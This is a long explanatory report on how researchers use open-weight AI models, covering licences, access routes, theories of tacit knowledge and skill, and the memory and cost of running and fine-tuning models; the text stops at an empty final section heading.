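# Open-Weight AI Models in Research: Who Can Use Them, What Skills They Require, and What This Means for Policy

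## Open-weight models and the ways researchers use them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the models discussed here are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. No ordinary university department can spend that much, so a free download looks like a large benefit to research, though its size depends on who can use the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible, and points out that an open-weight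 model with heavy computing needs may stay out of reach for many researchers. Open weights may therefore let more people do advanced research, or they may mostly help groups that already have the computers and expertise.

### What the download contains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that might come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, and training sets their values. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the token that actually follows, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The model's abilities in grammar, chemistry or computer code are spread across the weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in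 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the software developer Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes.

Weights are useless without instructions for running them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a model open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the complete set of probabilities for any input. It defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Claude and GPT are closed in this sense. Users reach them only through a website or an API, an interface through which software sends requests to a model that someone else runs.

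A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. This helps researchers study why a model behaves as it does, because the weights alone don't show what it was trained on. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), published by Ai2, the American institute that builds the fully open Olmo models, describes one example. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and copies of the weights saved partway through training to show that paraphrased test questions in the training data can inflate a model's apparent progress. Ai2 has an interest in advertising such work, but the researchers could not have searched the training data for those paraphrases if only the weights had been released.

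People often call all of these models "open source", which is usually wrong. *The Open Source AI Definition* of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the parameters, the full training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require all of the data itself. The Initiative's answers to questions about the final text, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, justify this with the example of medical AI, where the law may allow a developer to train on patient records but not to share them. Even so, few models qualify. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, and that Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)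 and found that none included the data information.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model for all users at once. Once weights are public, hosting sites can delete their copies, but as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall copies people have already stored.

### What a licence may still forbid

Model weights come with a licence, and some licences are quite restrictive. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), who helped build Olmo, divides them into permissive and custom licences. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, change, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the notice. Custom licences add conditions, such as requiring derivative models to carry the original's name or users to follow an acceptable-use policy. Google's terms for the first three generations of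 its Gemma models also let the company restrict use remotely. Other conditions depend on revenue. Under the Kimi K3 licence, as quoted by Willison, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months.

A university laboratory is unlikely to meet a threshold like that. Acceptable-use rules could matter more, for instance to a laboratory that studies misuse. It is uncertain how enforceable any of these terms are, since courts have not tested most of them and the Open Source Initiative considers it unresolved whether anyone can hold copyright in model parameters.

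The main open-weight families of late 2026 are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and MiniMax from China; OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and some of Meta's Muse models from the United States; and Mistral from France. Amazon joined them on 1 December with Ergo, as Anews reported in *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). A family can also include models that researchers cannot download. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max as available only through an API. Licence terms also vary within a family. GLM-5.2 carries the MIT licence, while GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above 10 billion dollars.

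### Three routes to a model

The easiest way to use a closed model is through the developer's own API, which requires no installation and offers the strongest models. Other companies' cloud services also offer some closed models. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though customers cannot download the weights there either. Michaelov and colleagues describe several difficulties in drawing general conclusions from a closed model's answers. The plainest is that the model may change. On a test of identifying prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the work. A second difficulty is that the answer may not come from the language model alone. Hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator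 may have shaped it, and the researcher cannot separate their effects. Fully closed systems also do not provide the probabilities behind an answer. Asking the model how confident it is does not replace them, because the figure it states may not match the calculated one.

Other companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. Seven hosts offered Kimi K3 when its weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. For researchers, using a host is much like using a developer's API, except that if the host drops the model or raises the price, the same weights are available elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether a host really runs the same model. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve quantised versions without clearly saying so. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory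 but loses some accuracy. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of such hosts, recommends that published results identify the provider and the model variant, along with details such as the context limit (how much text the service accepts at once) and any retries.

Self-hosting, or running the weights on one's own machines, gives researchers the most control. Solaiman and colleagues also count rented cloud servers as self-hosting when the user sets up and runs the model there. Researchers can keep one version permanently, read every probability and intermediate value, and change anything. With local hardware, sensitive data never leaves the building. Self-hosting requires equipment, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars for the largest models, and someone's time to set it up and maintain it.

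Results can vary even with self-hosting, partly because of differences between inference engines, the programs that run models. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) sets out to measure how much the choice of engine alone affects results, using five engines, five open-weight models and four standard tests. The study self-hosted everything because a managed platform would have added components that could not be held fixed. The real advantage of self-hosting is that researchers can find and report the sources of variation that remain.

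### Kinds of use, from easier to harder

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, categorizes how researchers used models in several hundred papers. Most of the definitions and examples that follow come from its categories.

Prompting means giving a model an input and studying the output. It works with every form of access and doesn't require the weights. Researchers at the universities of Nanjing and Illinois, for example, used only prompting to compare how well 26 open and closed models wrote working code. Nearly all the closed-model papers in the sample also used only prompting.

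Running a model locally may involve the same prompts, but someone also has to pick a version that fits the available memory, install an inference engine and get the two to work together. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) presents a workflow that turns pictures of queues, such as those in a health service, into working simulations. The formal evaluation used institutional computing equipment, but in an informal check the whole workflow also ran on a desktop computer with one gaming graphics card, using quantised Qwen and Gemma models.

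Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. The examples usually pair a question with the desired answer, and the training program often adjusts only a fraction of the weights. A group at Ohio State University assembled a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open models on it. One of the fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest closed models, on many chemistry tasks. Some developers of closed models sell limited fine-tuning through an API. The OpenAI service that Miller and colleagues examined accepted a file of at most 512 megabytes and reported a few error and accuracy figures. Users could not see what changed inside the model or use their own training method.

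Researchers examine a model's internals by reading its weights or the intermediate values it computes while processing text. They often then change something and observe the effect. One group in Singapore, for example, identified a few layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that seemed critical to safe behaviour, and edited them. The edited models resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and still performed well on harmless requests.

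Continued pretraining resumes a model's first and largest stage of training, using a large body of unlabelled text, and usually updates all or most of the weights. One team continued pretraining Llama 2 on medical articles, abstracts and guidelines, and another did the same with GPT-2 on Spanish text. No fixed quantity of data separates continued pretraining from fine-tuning, and Miller and colleagues relied mainly on the papers' wording to tell them apart.

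This order is rough, because examining a small model can take far less computing power than fine-tuning a large one, though it requires more knowledge of how models work. Some projects also fall outside the order, such as compressing models, testing them on different hardware or joining them together. A group at Cairo University, for example, joined an image-recognition model to a language model to draft reports on chest X-rays.

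### Studying models and using them as instruments

Two groups of researchers use open-weight models, though people arguing about what open weights do "for research" often treat them as one. Some researchers study how AI models work, where they fail and how to train them better. Others work in medicine, chemistry or operations research and use a model as a tool, like a microscope or a statistics package. The Singapore team belongs to the first group and the builders of queue simulations to the second.

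Researchers differ in how much access to a model they need. Anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour by its internal mechanism must have the weights, and Michaelov and colleagues judge that even the weights are only sometimes enough, because the explanation may lie in the training data. But a closed model is adequate for generating candidate solutions that the researcher can verify by other means. For example, a chemist who asks for possible compounds and then tests them in the laboratory does not need to know how the model produced the list.

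Much instrumental use lies between those extremes. If a sociologist uses a model to sort ten thousand interview answers into categories, the model is the measuring instrument, and an unannounced update halfway through would spoil the data. The queuing workflow uses open weights for this kind of reason. The paper describing it argues that commercial models and their terms may change, and that health organisations may not be allowed to send their data to an outside service. Such users want an unchanging model that they can run on their own premises, and they may never examine its internals.

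Some work belongs to both groups, such as the Ohio State project, which was research on training methods that produced a tool for chemists. The distinction still matters because most of the papers that Miller and colleagues collected come from computer science and AI, so they provide much more evidence about people who study models than about people who use them as instruments.

### Weights, computing power and skill

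To benefit from an open-weight model, a researcher needs access to the weights, computing power to run or train the model, and someone who knows how to do it. A hosting company can supply the computing power for prompting, and a well-made interface reduces the technical knowledge required, but neither is much help to a group that wants to try a new method of continued pretraining.

The evidence differs on which condition keeps out people who could otherwise do the work, partly because the work differs. Researchers studying the most advanced AI behaviour lack the weights, since the leading models are closed and open ones reach the same level about four months later by Mozilla's estimate. For continued pretraining, Miller and colleagues suspect that a lack of data and computing resources holds researchers back. They cite both expertise and computing power to explain why people outside computer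 science may prefer closed models.

Among 1,411 developers in a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named anything else. Concerns about security, privacy or compliance followed at 26%, ongoing maintenance at 24%, complexity of deployment at 23% and lack of specialised support at 22%. Fewer developers, 18%, named difficulty with fine-tuning. However, larger companies were no better than small ones at getting open models into production, and Mozilla concludes from this that the obstacle is tooling rather than budget. Most of the respondents presumably build products, and a doctoral student with one graphics card may face a different obstacle.

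## Theory: what users need besides the weights

Several theories, most of them older than language models, predict who benefits when a useful tool or discovery becomes available to everyone. They disagree mainly about how much of the necessary know-how comes with it and how much only experienced people have.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing or from each other and find hard to put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who points out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that someone can know how to ride a bicycle and still be unable to explain how they keep their balance. According to Polanyi, this is because people attend to one thing by relying on their awareness of many others. They can describe what they attend to, but are unsure of what they rely on or don't know it at all.

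The sociologist Harry Collins looked for this kind of knowledge in physics laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. Money was not the main obstacle, because the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

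Even so, nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. How many visits they needed depended partly on the expertise they already had. The person passing on the skill also had to have used it. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

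Some knowledge was missing because nobody knew that it mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory learned only from experience that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Instructions could also be too strict. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one British group found impossible. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

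Other knowledge was missing because people withheld it. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contained enough to show that the authors had done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help those with something to offer in return, and half of the twelve main transfers of information followed earlier exchanges between the same laboratories. The distinction matters for open weights because a developer can publish a training recipe it has withheld, but it can't publish what its engineers don't realise they know. Where know-how is shared through favours and friendships, well-connected groups will also get more from a free download than isolated ones.

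Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins acknowledges that he chose an unusually favourable case. The field was new, so physicists had not learned its tricks as students, and the skill involved visible equipment. He also accepts that someone might one day build the laser from publications alone. *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, by Collins and Evans, takes a stronger position and defines tacit knowledge as something people can gain only through social interaction.

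A later case is harder to interpret. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, a candidate material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Western laboratories repeated the measurement only in 1999, about twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them. The two sides also distrusted each other, which could have slowed the replication by itself. A *Nature* editorial on the same dispute, *A little knowledge* (2014), calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

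### What an organisation already knows

Economists and management scholars explain differences in uptake by what an organisation already knew. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on related knowledge the firm already has. For example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

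Cohen and Levinthal think a firm can buy only some of this ability by hiring staff or consultants. New technical staff take a long time to become useful because they don't know the firm's routines and problems, and some people need to have both technical and local knowledge. A hospital research unit that hires a machine-learning engineer for six months might have the same trouble, because the engineer doesn't know which patient records are unreliable and the clinicians can't tell which of the model's errors are fixable.

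The theory also predicts that early differences grow. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to judge new developments in it, so it sees no reason to start again, and catching up gets more expensive each year. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". On this account, a research group that ignored language models in 2023 would find it harder to use one in 2026, even though the models were much better and still free to download.

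To test the theory, Cohen and Levinthal analysed research and development spending in up to 1,719 business units of American manufacturers between 1975 and 1977. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more when useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. They treated basic science as harder to absorb than applied science because it is less tailored to a firm's needs. Spending as a share of sales rose with the relevance of basic science (a coefficient of 0.189) but not with that of applied science (−0.080), and the difference was statistically significant. Computer science was an exception, with a coefficient similar to those of some basic sciences. They suggest this may be because the field was moving so fast that firms needed more research to keep up.

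This evidence is indirect, because the study measured firms' spending rather than their learning, and university departments differ from manufacturers. Still, it suggests that organizations can build skill in response to the knowledge available to them. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more of their competitors' knowledge leaked out, apparently because there was more to pick up. Freely available weights could likewise give a research group a reason to train its students. The theory also has a limit, since a firm's own research doesn't help it absorb knowledge that anyone can absorb without special expertise. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over how close they come to being usable without such expertise.

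### Countries with many trained people

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses in most parts of an economy. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most from it, even if another country invented it. The spread depends on "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that give many people the engineering knowledge to apply the technology. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemical breakthroughs, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools across many industries. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics, while computers spread more widely through the American economy.

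Applied to research, Ding's argument implies that a country would gain more from open weights by training thousands of competent users across its universities than by supporting a few outstanding laboratories. This is an extrapolation, because Ding's evidence concerns national productivity over decades.

Reviewers in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly accept the book's emphasis on spread but find gaps. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is of little use for prediction, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know which kinds of training institution work, without having to infer it from the outcome. Ding concedes that he does not specify this. He claims only that mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures in the first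 industrial revolution, and universities, which taught computer science in the third, both widened the supply of engineering knowledge. David Kang offers another explanation of the Japanese case, that Japan was simply too small to overtake the United States. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and so could drive its own spread. If it does, a wide base of trained people would matter less than it did for electricity.

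### Copying a model and downloading one

GPT-3 shows how much more people need when they cannot download a model's weights. OpenAI trained the model in 2020 and sold access to it without releasing the weights, so anyone else who wanted a similar model had to train one. That took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a very large body of text, knowledge of the training methods, and people able to combine them. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, formed to replicate GPT-3. Its largest attempt, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta, with far greater resources, trained a full-size model, OPT-175B, and in 2022 reported performance comparable to GPT-3's.

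Downloading a finished model avoids nearly all of that work, but users still have to pay to run it. At 16 bits per weight, a model of GPT-3's size takes up 350 gigabytes. The best graphics processors of 2022 held 80 gigabytes each, so a laboratory needed five to load the model.

Computing gets cheaper, which should reduce that cost. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that those who could already afford it can do more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hardware for a certain model costs $200,000 and the price halves. A group with $100,000 can now run the model for the first time. A company with $10 million could already buy 50 such set-ups and can now buy 100, so its absolute lead over the group grows from 50 set-ups to 99.

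How much the small group gains then depends on its research question. The company's hundred set-ups make no difference if the group wants to classify old parish records, but they may matter a lot if it wants to be first to discover a new training method, because the company can try many more ideas in the same month.

Solaiman and colleagues bring these concerns together in a framework for language models and other generative AI, which divides access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing covers hardware, hosting and running costs. They estimate that in early 2025 the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3 locally cost at least $256,000, not including servers. Technical usability covers interfaces, software libraries and the user's own skill, which they say limits who can benefit. Utility is whether the model can do what the user needs. Their comparison lists eight languages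 for Llama 3.1, but Amharic isn't one of them, so a group studying Amharic texts might gain little from that model even with excellent computers and programmers. The framework sorts obstacles but doesn't predict which one will limit a given user.

### A worked example with 1,000 research groups

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether the same groups lack both hardware and skill. Suppose 1,000 research groups would each benefit from a particular model. 300 have adequate hardware, 400 have adequate skill, and a group needs both to use the weights. At first none of the groups has the weights, and then the developer releases them for free.

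If hardware and skill are independent, 40% of the 300 groups with hardware also have the skill, so 120 groups gain from the release. In universities the two are probably correlated, since a well-funded department can buy processors and hire the people to run them. If 80% of the groups with hardware have the skill, 240 groups gain.

| What the group has before the release | Independent | Correlated |
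|---|---|---|
| Hardware and skill | 120 | 240 |
| Hardware only | 180 | 60 |
| Skill only | 280 | 160 |
| Neither | 420 | 540 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In general, if a share *h* of *N* groups has hardware and a share *s* has skill, the number with both is *N*(*hs* + *c*), where *c* is the covariance, which measures how much hardware and skill tend to occur together. The covariance is zero in the independent case and 0.12 in the correlated one. With these shares, the number with both could be anywhere from 0 to 300, so knowing how many groups have hardware and how many have skill is not enough to tell how many will gain.

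Now suppose that a government gives every group adequate hardware as well. All 400 skilled groups can then use the model, which is 280 more than before if hardware and skill are independent, but only 160 more if they are correlated. If the government supplies skill to every group instead, the 300 groups with adequate hardware can use the model, an increase of 180 or 60 respectively. To reach all 1,000 groups, the government has to supply both.

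Correlation therefore makes the release look more successful and any single form of help look less successful. It also increases the number of groups that need both kinds of help, from 420 to 540. If a programme with a small budget gave hardware to 100 groups picked at random from the 700 without any, about 40 would become users in the independent case and about 23 in the correlated one. If it could identify groups that had the skill and lacked only the hardware, all 100 would become users.

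The example omits several complications. The hardware a group needs depends on the kind of use, and groups can rent it. Skill can partly replace hardware, because someone who knows how to quantise a model can fit it on a cheaper machine. Some of the 1,000 groups would already be using a closed model and would gain only what the open model adds. And if Cohen and Levinthal are right, free weights would lead some groups to acquire the skill, so the figure of 400 would change.

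### When tools supply the skill

The opposing prediction is that tacit know-how gets written down or built into products, so that newcomers need less of it over time. The laser study contains early signs of both. By the time Collins published, a journal had printed an unusually detailed article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the machining tool. A group at an American university was trying to build a laser from the article, but it had first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and the outcome was not yet known. Two Canadian firms had also begun manufacturing the laser, and one British laboratory had bought a laser after failing to build its own.

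A model's weights are more like a manufactured laser than a journal article about one, and unlike a laser, they can be copied perfectly. Much of the work of using them has also become easier. Solaiman and colleagues point to chat interfaces, free courses, and libraries of ready-made code for running and fine-tuning models. These let people without technical training do technical tasks and help groups with few resources catch up.

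AI assistants could go further by explaining error messages, and agents that can install and adapt a model could do the work themselves. Running and fine-tuning a model happens almost entirely in software, so an agent can try a command, read the error and try again. It can therefore practise the skill as well as describe it. This weakens the analogy with the laser study, where people who knew all the details but had never built the device failed as teachers. Read strictly, the study implies that an assistant that had learned only from text would fail too. The analogy would be stronger for a chemistry experiment, because somebody still has to handle the glassware.

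Tools may not supply judgement about the result. A program can fine-tune a model on a sociologist's interviews even if two of the categories overlap, and the output will look just as tidy. Users also can't see the know-how built into a tool, so they may not notice when it makes a bad choice. Some of this judgement can be written down when researchers have a reason to try. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists repeating earlier studies and describe how the work made the psychologists reflect on the role of skill and experience, and on what should count as the same experiment. This suggests the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can move, though how far may differ between fields.

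### Observations that would favour each view

If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, then among groups with the same model, hardware and written guides, those who know someone who has done the work before should succeed more often. Placing an experienced person in a group for a month should also help more than improving the guide. The opposing prediction is better supported if newcomers who don't know anyone experienced finish the same tasks about as often as experienced users, and the remaining gap shrinks with each generation of tools.

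Absorptive capacity predicts that groups with more earlier related work will be more likely to take up open-weight models, and that groups without any will fall further behind even as costs drop. Many first-time users from departments with no history of computing would be evidence against it. Applied to research, Ding's argument predicts that countries with broad technical training will use the models across many disciplines and ordinary universities, while countries with a few excellent laboratories will use them mainly in those laboratories. The access and performance effects can occur together, because the number of groups working at any fixed level of capability can grow while the best-funded laboratories still produce most first-of-their-kind results.

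Some of these patterns would be hard to tell apart in practice. Groups with good contacts also tend to have money and earlier experience, so a researcher who measured only one of these would credit it with the effects of the others. An experiment could separate them better by randomly giving some groups hardware, some an experienced colleague and some an AI assistant, and then checking whether they completed the same project correctly. Download counts are much easier to obtain, but they include groups that never got the model to work.

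## Hardware, cost and performance: what a research group can run

Whether a downloaded model will run on a particular machine depends mainly on memory, which can be estimated by multiplying the number of weights by the size of each weight. Eight bits make a byte, so a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes (GB). At 8 bits per weight it takes 8 GB, and at 4 bits 4 GB. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, warn people who analyse interviews that even a small model such as Qwen-8B needs about 8 GB to load, which matches the 8-bit figure. A laptop with 16 GB of memory could hold the 8-bit version but not the 16-bit one, because the operating system needs space too.

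By the same calculation, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits and need at least eighteen graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight, so it needs at least twenty. Six of Nvidia's newer B300 processors, which have 288 GB each, would also be enough, though each costs far more.

### Quantisation, working memory and speed

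Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its weights. A program splits the weights into small blocks, stores a scaling factor for each block, and replaces every weight with the nearest of a few permitted values. Four bits allow sixteen values and one bit allows two. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists an extreme case, Bonsai-27B, which uses 1.125 bits per weight. (One 16-bit scaling factor for every 128 weights would account for the extra 0.125 bits.) Its 27 billion weights fit into 3.9 GB instead of 54 GB, and it produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop while keeping roughly 90% of the 16-bit version's benchmark scores. The loss on a particular task can be much larger than the average loss. A group that wants to extract drug doses from clinical notes, for example, should first compare the compressed model with the full one on some of its own notes.

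Running a model also takes working memory. The software stores intermediate values for every token it has processed to avoid recalculating them for the next one. A common design with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, each of which stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 131 kilobytes per token, or about 4.2 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words). Ten people working on texts of that length at the same time would need 42 GB, about ten times as much as the 4-bit weights.

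Many of the largest open models have a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation but not memory. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing calculation selects a few of them for each token. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights but applies only 37 billion to each token. A token takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight, so DeepSeek-R1 needs 74 billion operations where an ordinary model of its size would need 1.34 trillion. But the next token may require different experts, so the machine has to keep all 671 billion weights in memory. At 4 bits per weight, they take up 336 GB, which requires five 80 GB processors.

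A user with one graphics processor can keep most of the model's experts in the computer's ordinary memory and accept a lower speed. To produce a token, the machine has to read every active weight, which for DeepSeek-R1 is 18.5 GB at 4 bits. If the memory delivers 100 GB a second, the limit is about five tokens a second. One person asking questions could tolerate that speed, but generating 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take more than four and a half days.

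### Memory for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running it. A common set-up uses an optimiser called Adam, the routine that decides how far to adjust each weight. For each weight, it stores:

- the weight itself at 16 bits (2 bytes);
- its gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed slightly (2 bytes);
- a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes);
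- running averages of past gradients and of their squares (8 bytes).

That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights. Two 80 GB processors could just hold this, but training also needs memory for the intermediate values computed for each example, so four would leave more room.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged. The weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, and the model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. *BA* has the same shape as *W*, but training sets only *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million,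 or 1/128 as many.

Only these new numbers need gradients and running averages. If every matrix in the 8-billion-weight model had this shape, LoRA would train 62.5 million numbers, which take up 1 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights add 16 GB at 16 bits or 4 GB at 4 bits. The total is 17 GB or 5 GB, plus the intermediate values, which often fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory.

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. The software still has to run each example through the whole model and trace the error back through it. It skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which are about a third of the arithmetic. The method also assumes that a fairly simple change to each matrix is enough. This often works for teaching a model a format or a set of categories. It is less reliable when the model has to learn a lot of new material, as in continued pretraining on a language that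 was rare in its training data. A larger *r* helps, but loses some of the saving.

The new numbers are called an adapter, and in this example they fit in a small file of about 125 megabytes. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, proposes using one small model with a different adapter for each repetitive task. A history department could keep a single model on its server and load one adapter for parish registers and another for court records.

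### What the computing costs

Rental prices for processors vary by provider and with demand. The costs below assume $3 an hour for one 80 GB processor and scale in proportion to that price. The memory figures leave out working space, so the processor counts are minimums.

| Task | Memory | 80 GB processors | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits | 4 GB | 1 | $3 |
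| Fine-tune it with LoRA (frozen weights at 16 bits) | 17 GB | 1 | $3 |
| Fine-tune all its weights | 128 GB | 2 | $6 |
| Run Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 | $54 |
| Fine-tune all of Kimi K3's weights | 44,800 GB | 560 | $1,680 |

Small fine-tuning jobs cost little because they finish quickly. Suppose a group fine-tunes the smaller model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in total. A processor such as Nvidia's H100 might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the job would take one hour of processor time. LoRA takes about four operations per weight per token and would need 40 minutes. The computing therefore costs about $3 for full fine-tuning and $2 for LoRA, and fifty failed attempts at full fine-tuning would cost $150. At these prices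 the saving hardly matters, and LoRA's main advantage is that it fits on one processor, perhaps one the group already owns, so nobody has to learn how to split a model across several.

Continued pretraining costs more, but perhaps less than people expect. Training the same model on 10 billion tokens would take about 333 processor-hours, or $1,000. A model with 70 billion weights would cost nearly $9,000 to train on the same number of tokens. Many research grants could cover that, but few doctoral students could pay for it themselves. These figures are for one successful run and exclude the data preparation and trial runs that usually come first.

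Renting eighteen processors for a month to keep Kimi K3 available would cost almost $39,000. Most groups would do much better to pay a host by the token. GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the autumn report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. For a sociologist sorting 10,000 interview answers, with 100 tokens of output for each, the output would cost $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $50 with Claude Fable 5, plus a charge for the input. Hosts can offer such prices because they process many customers' requests together in one pass through the weights, while a group's private copy would be idle for most of the day.

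Agents use many more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model also got less far, so it is fairer to compare costs on tasks that models complete equally well. On the shorter tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In August, shortly after AISI's comparison, DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla records as the first increase in list prices for an open model.

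Hosted training services let customers fine-tune large models on the service's processors. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched one called Tinker in October 2025. The customer writes the training procedure on an ordinary computer and sends examples to Tinker, which calculates the gradients and updates a LoRA adapter. Several customers can share one loaded copy of the model because only their adapters differ. The service removes the main hardware obstacle to fine-tuning a very large model, since even LoRA would otherwise require enough processors to hold all the frozen weights. Researchers get much more control than they would by uploading a file and receiving a few accuracy figures, and they can download the adapter afterwards. They still need good examples and a way to tell whether training helped, and they have to send their data to an outside company.

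### How far open models trail closed ones

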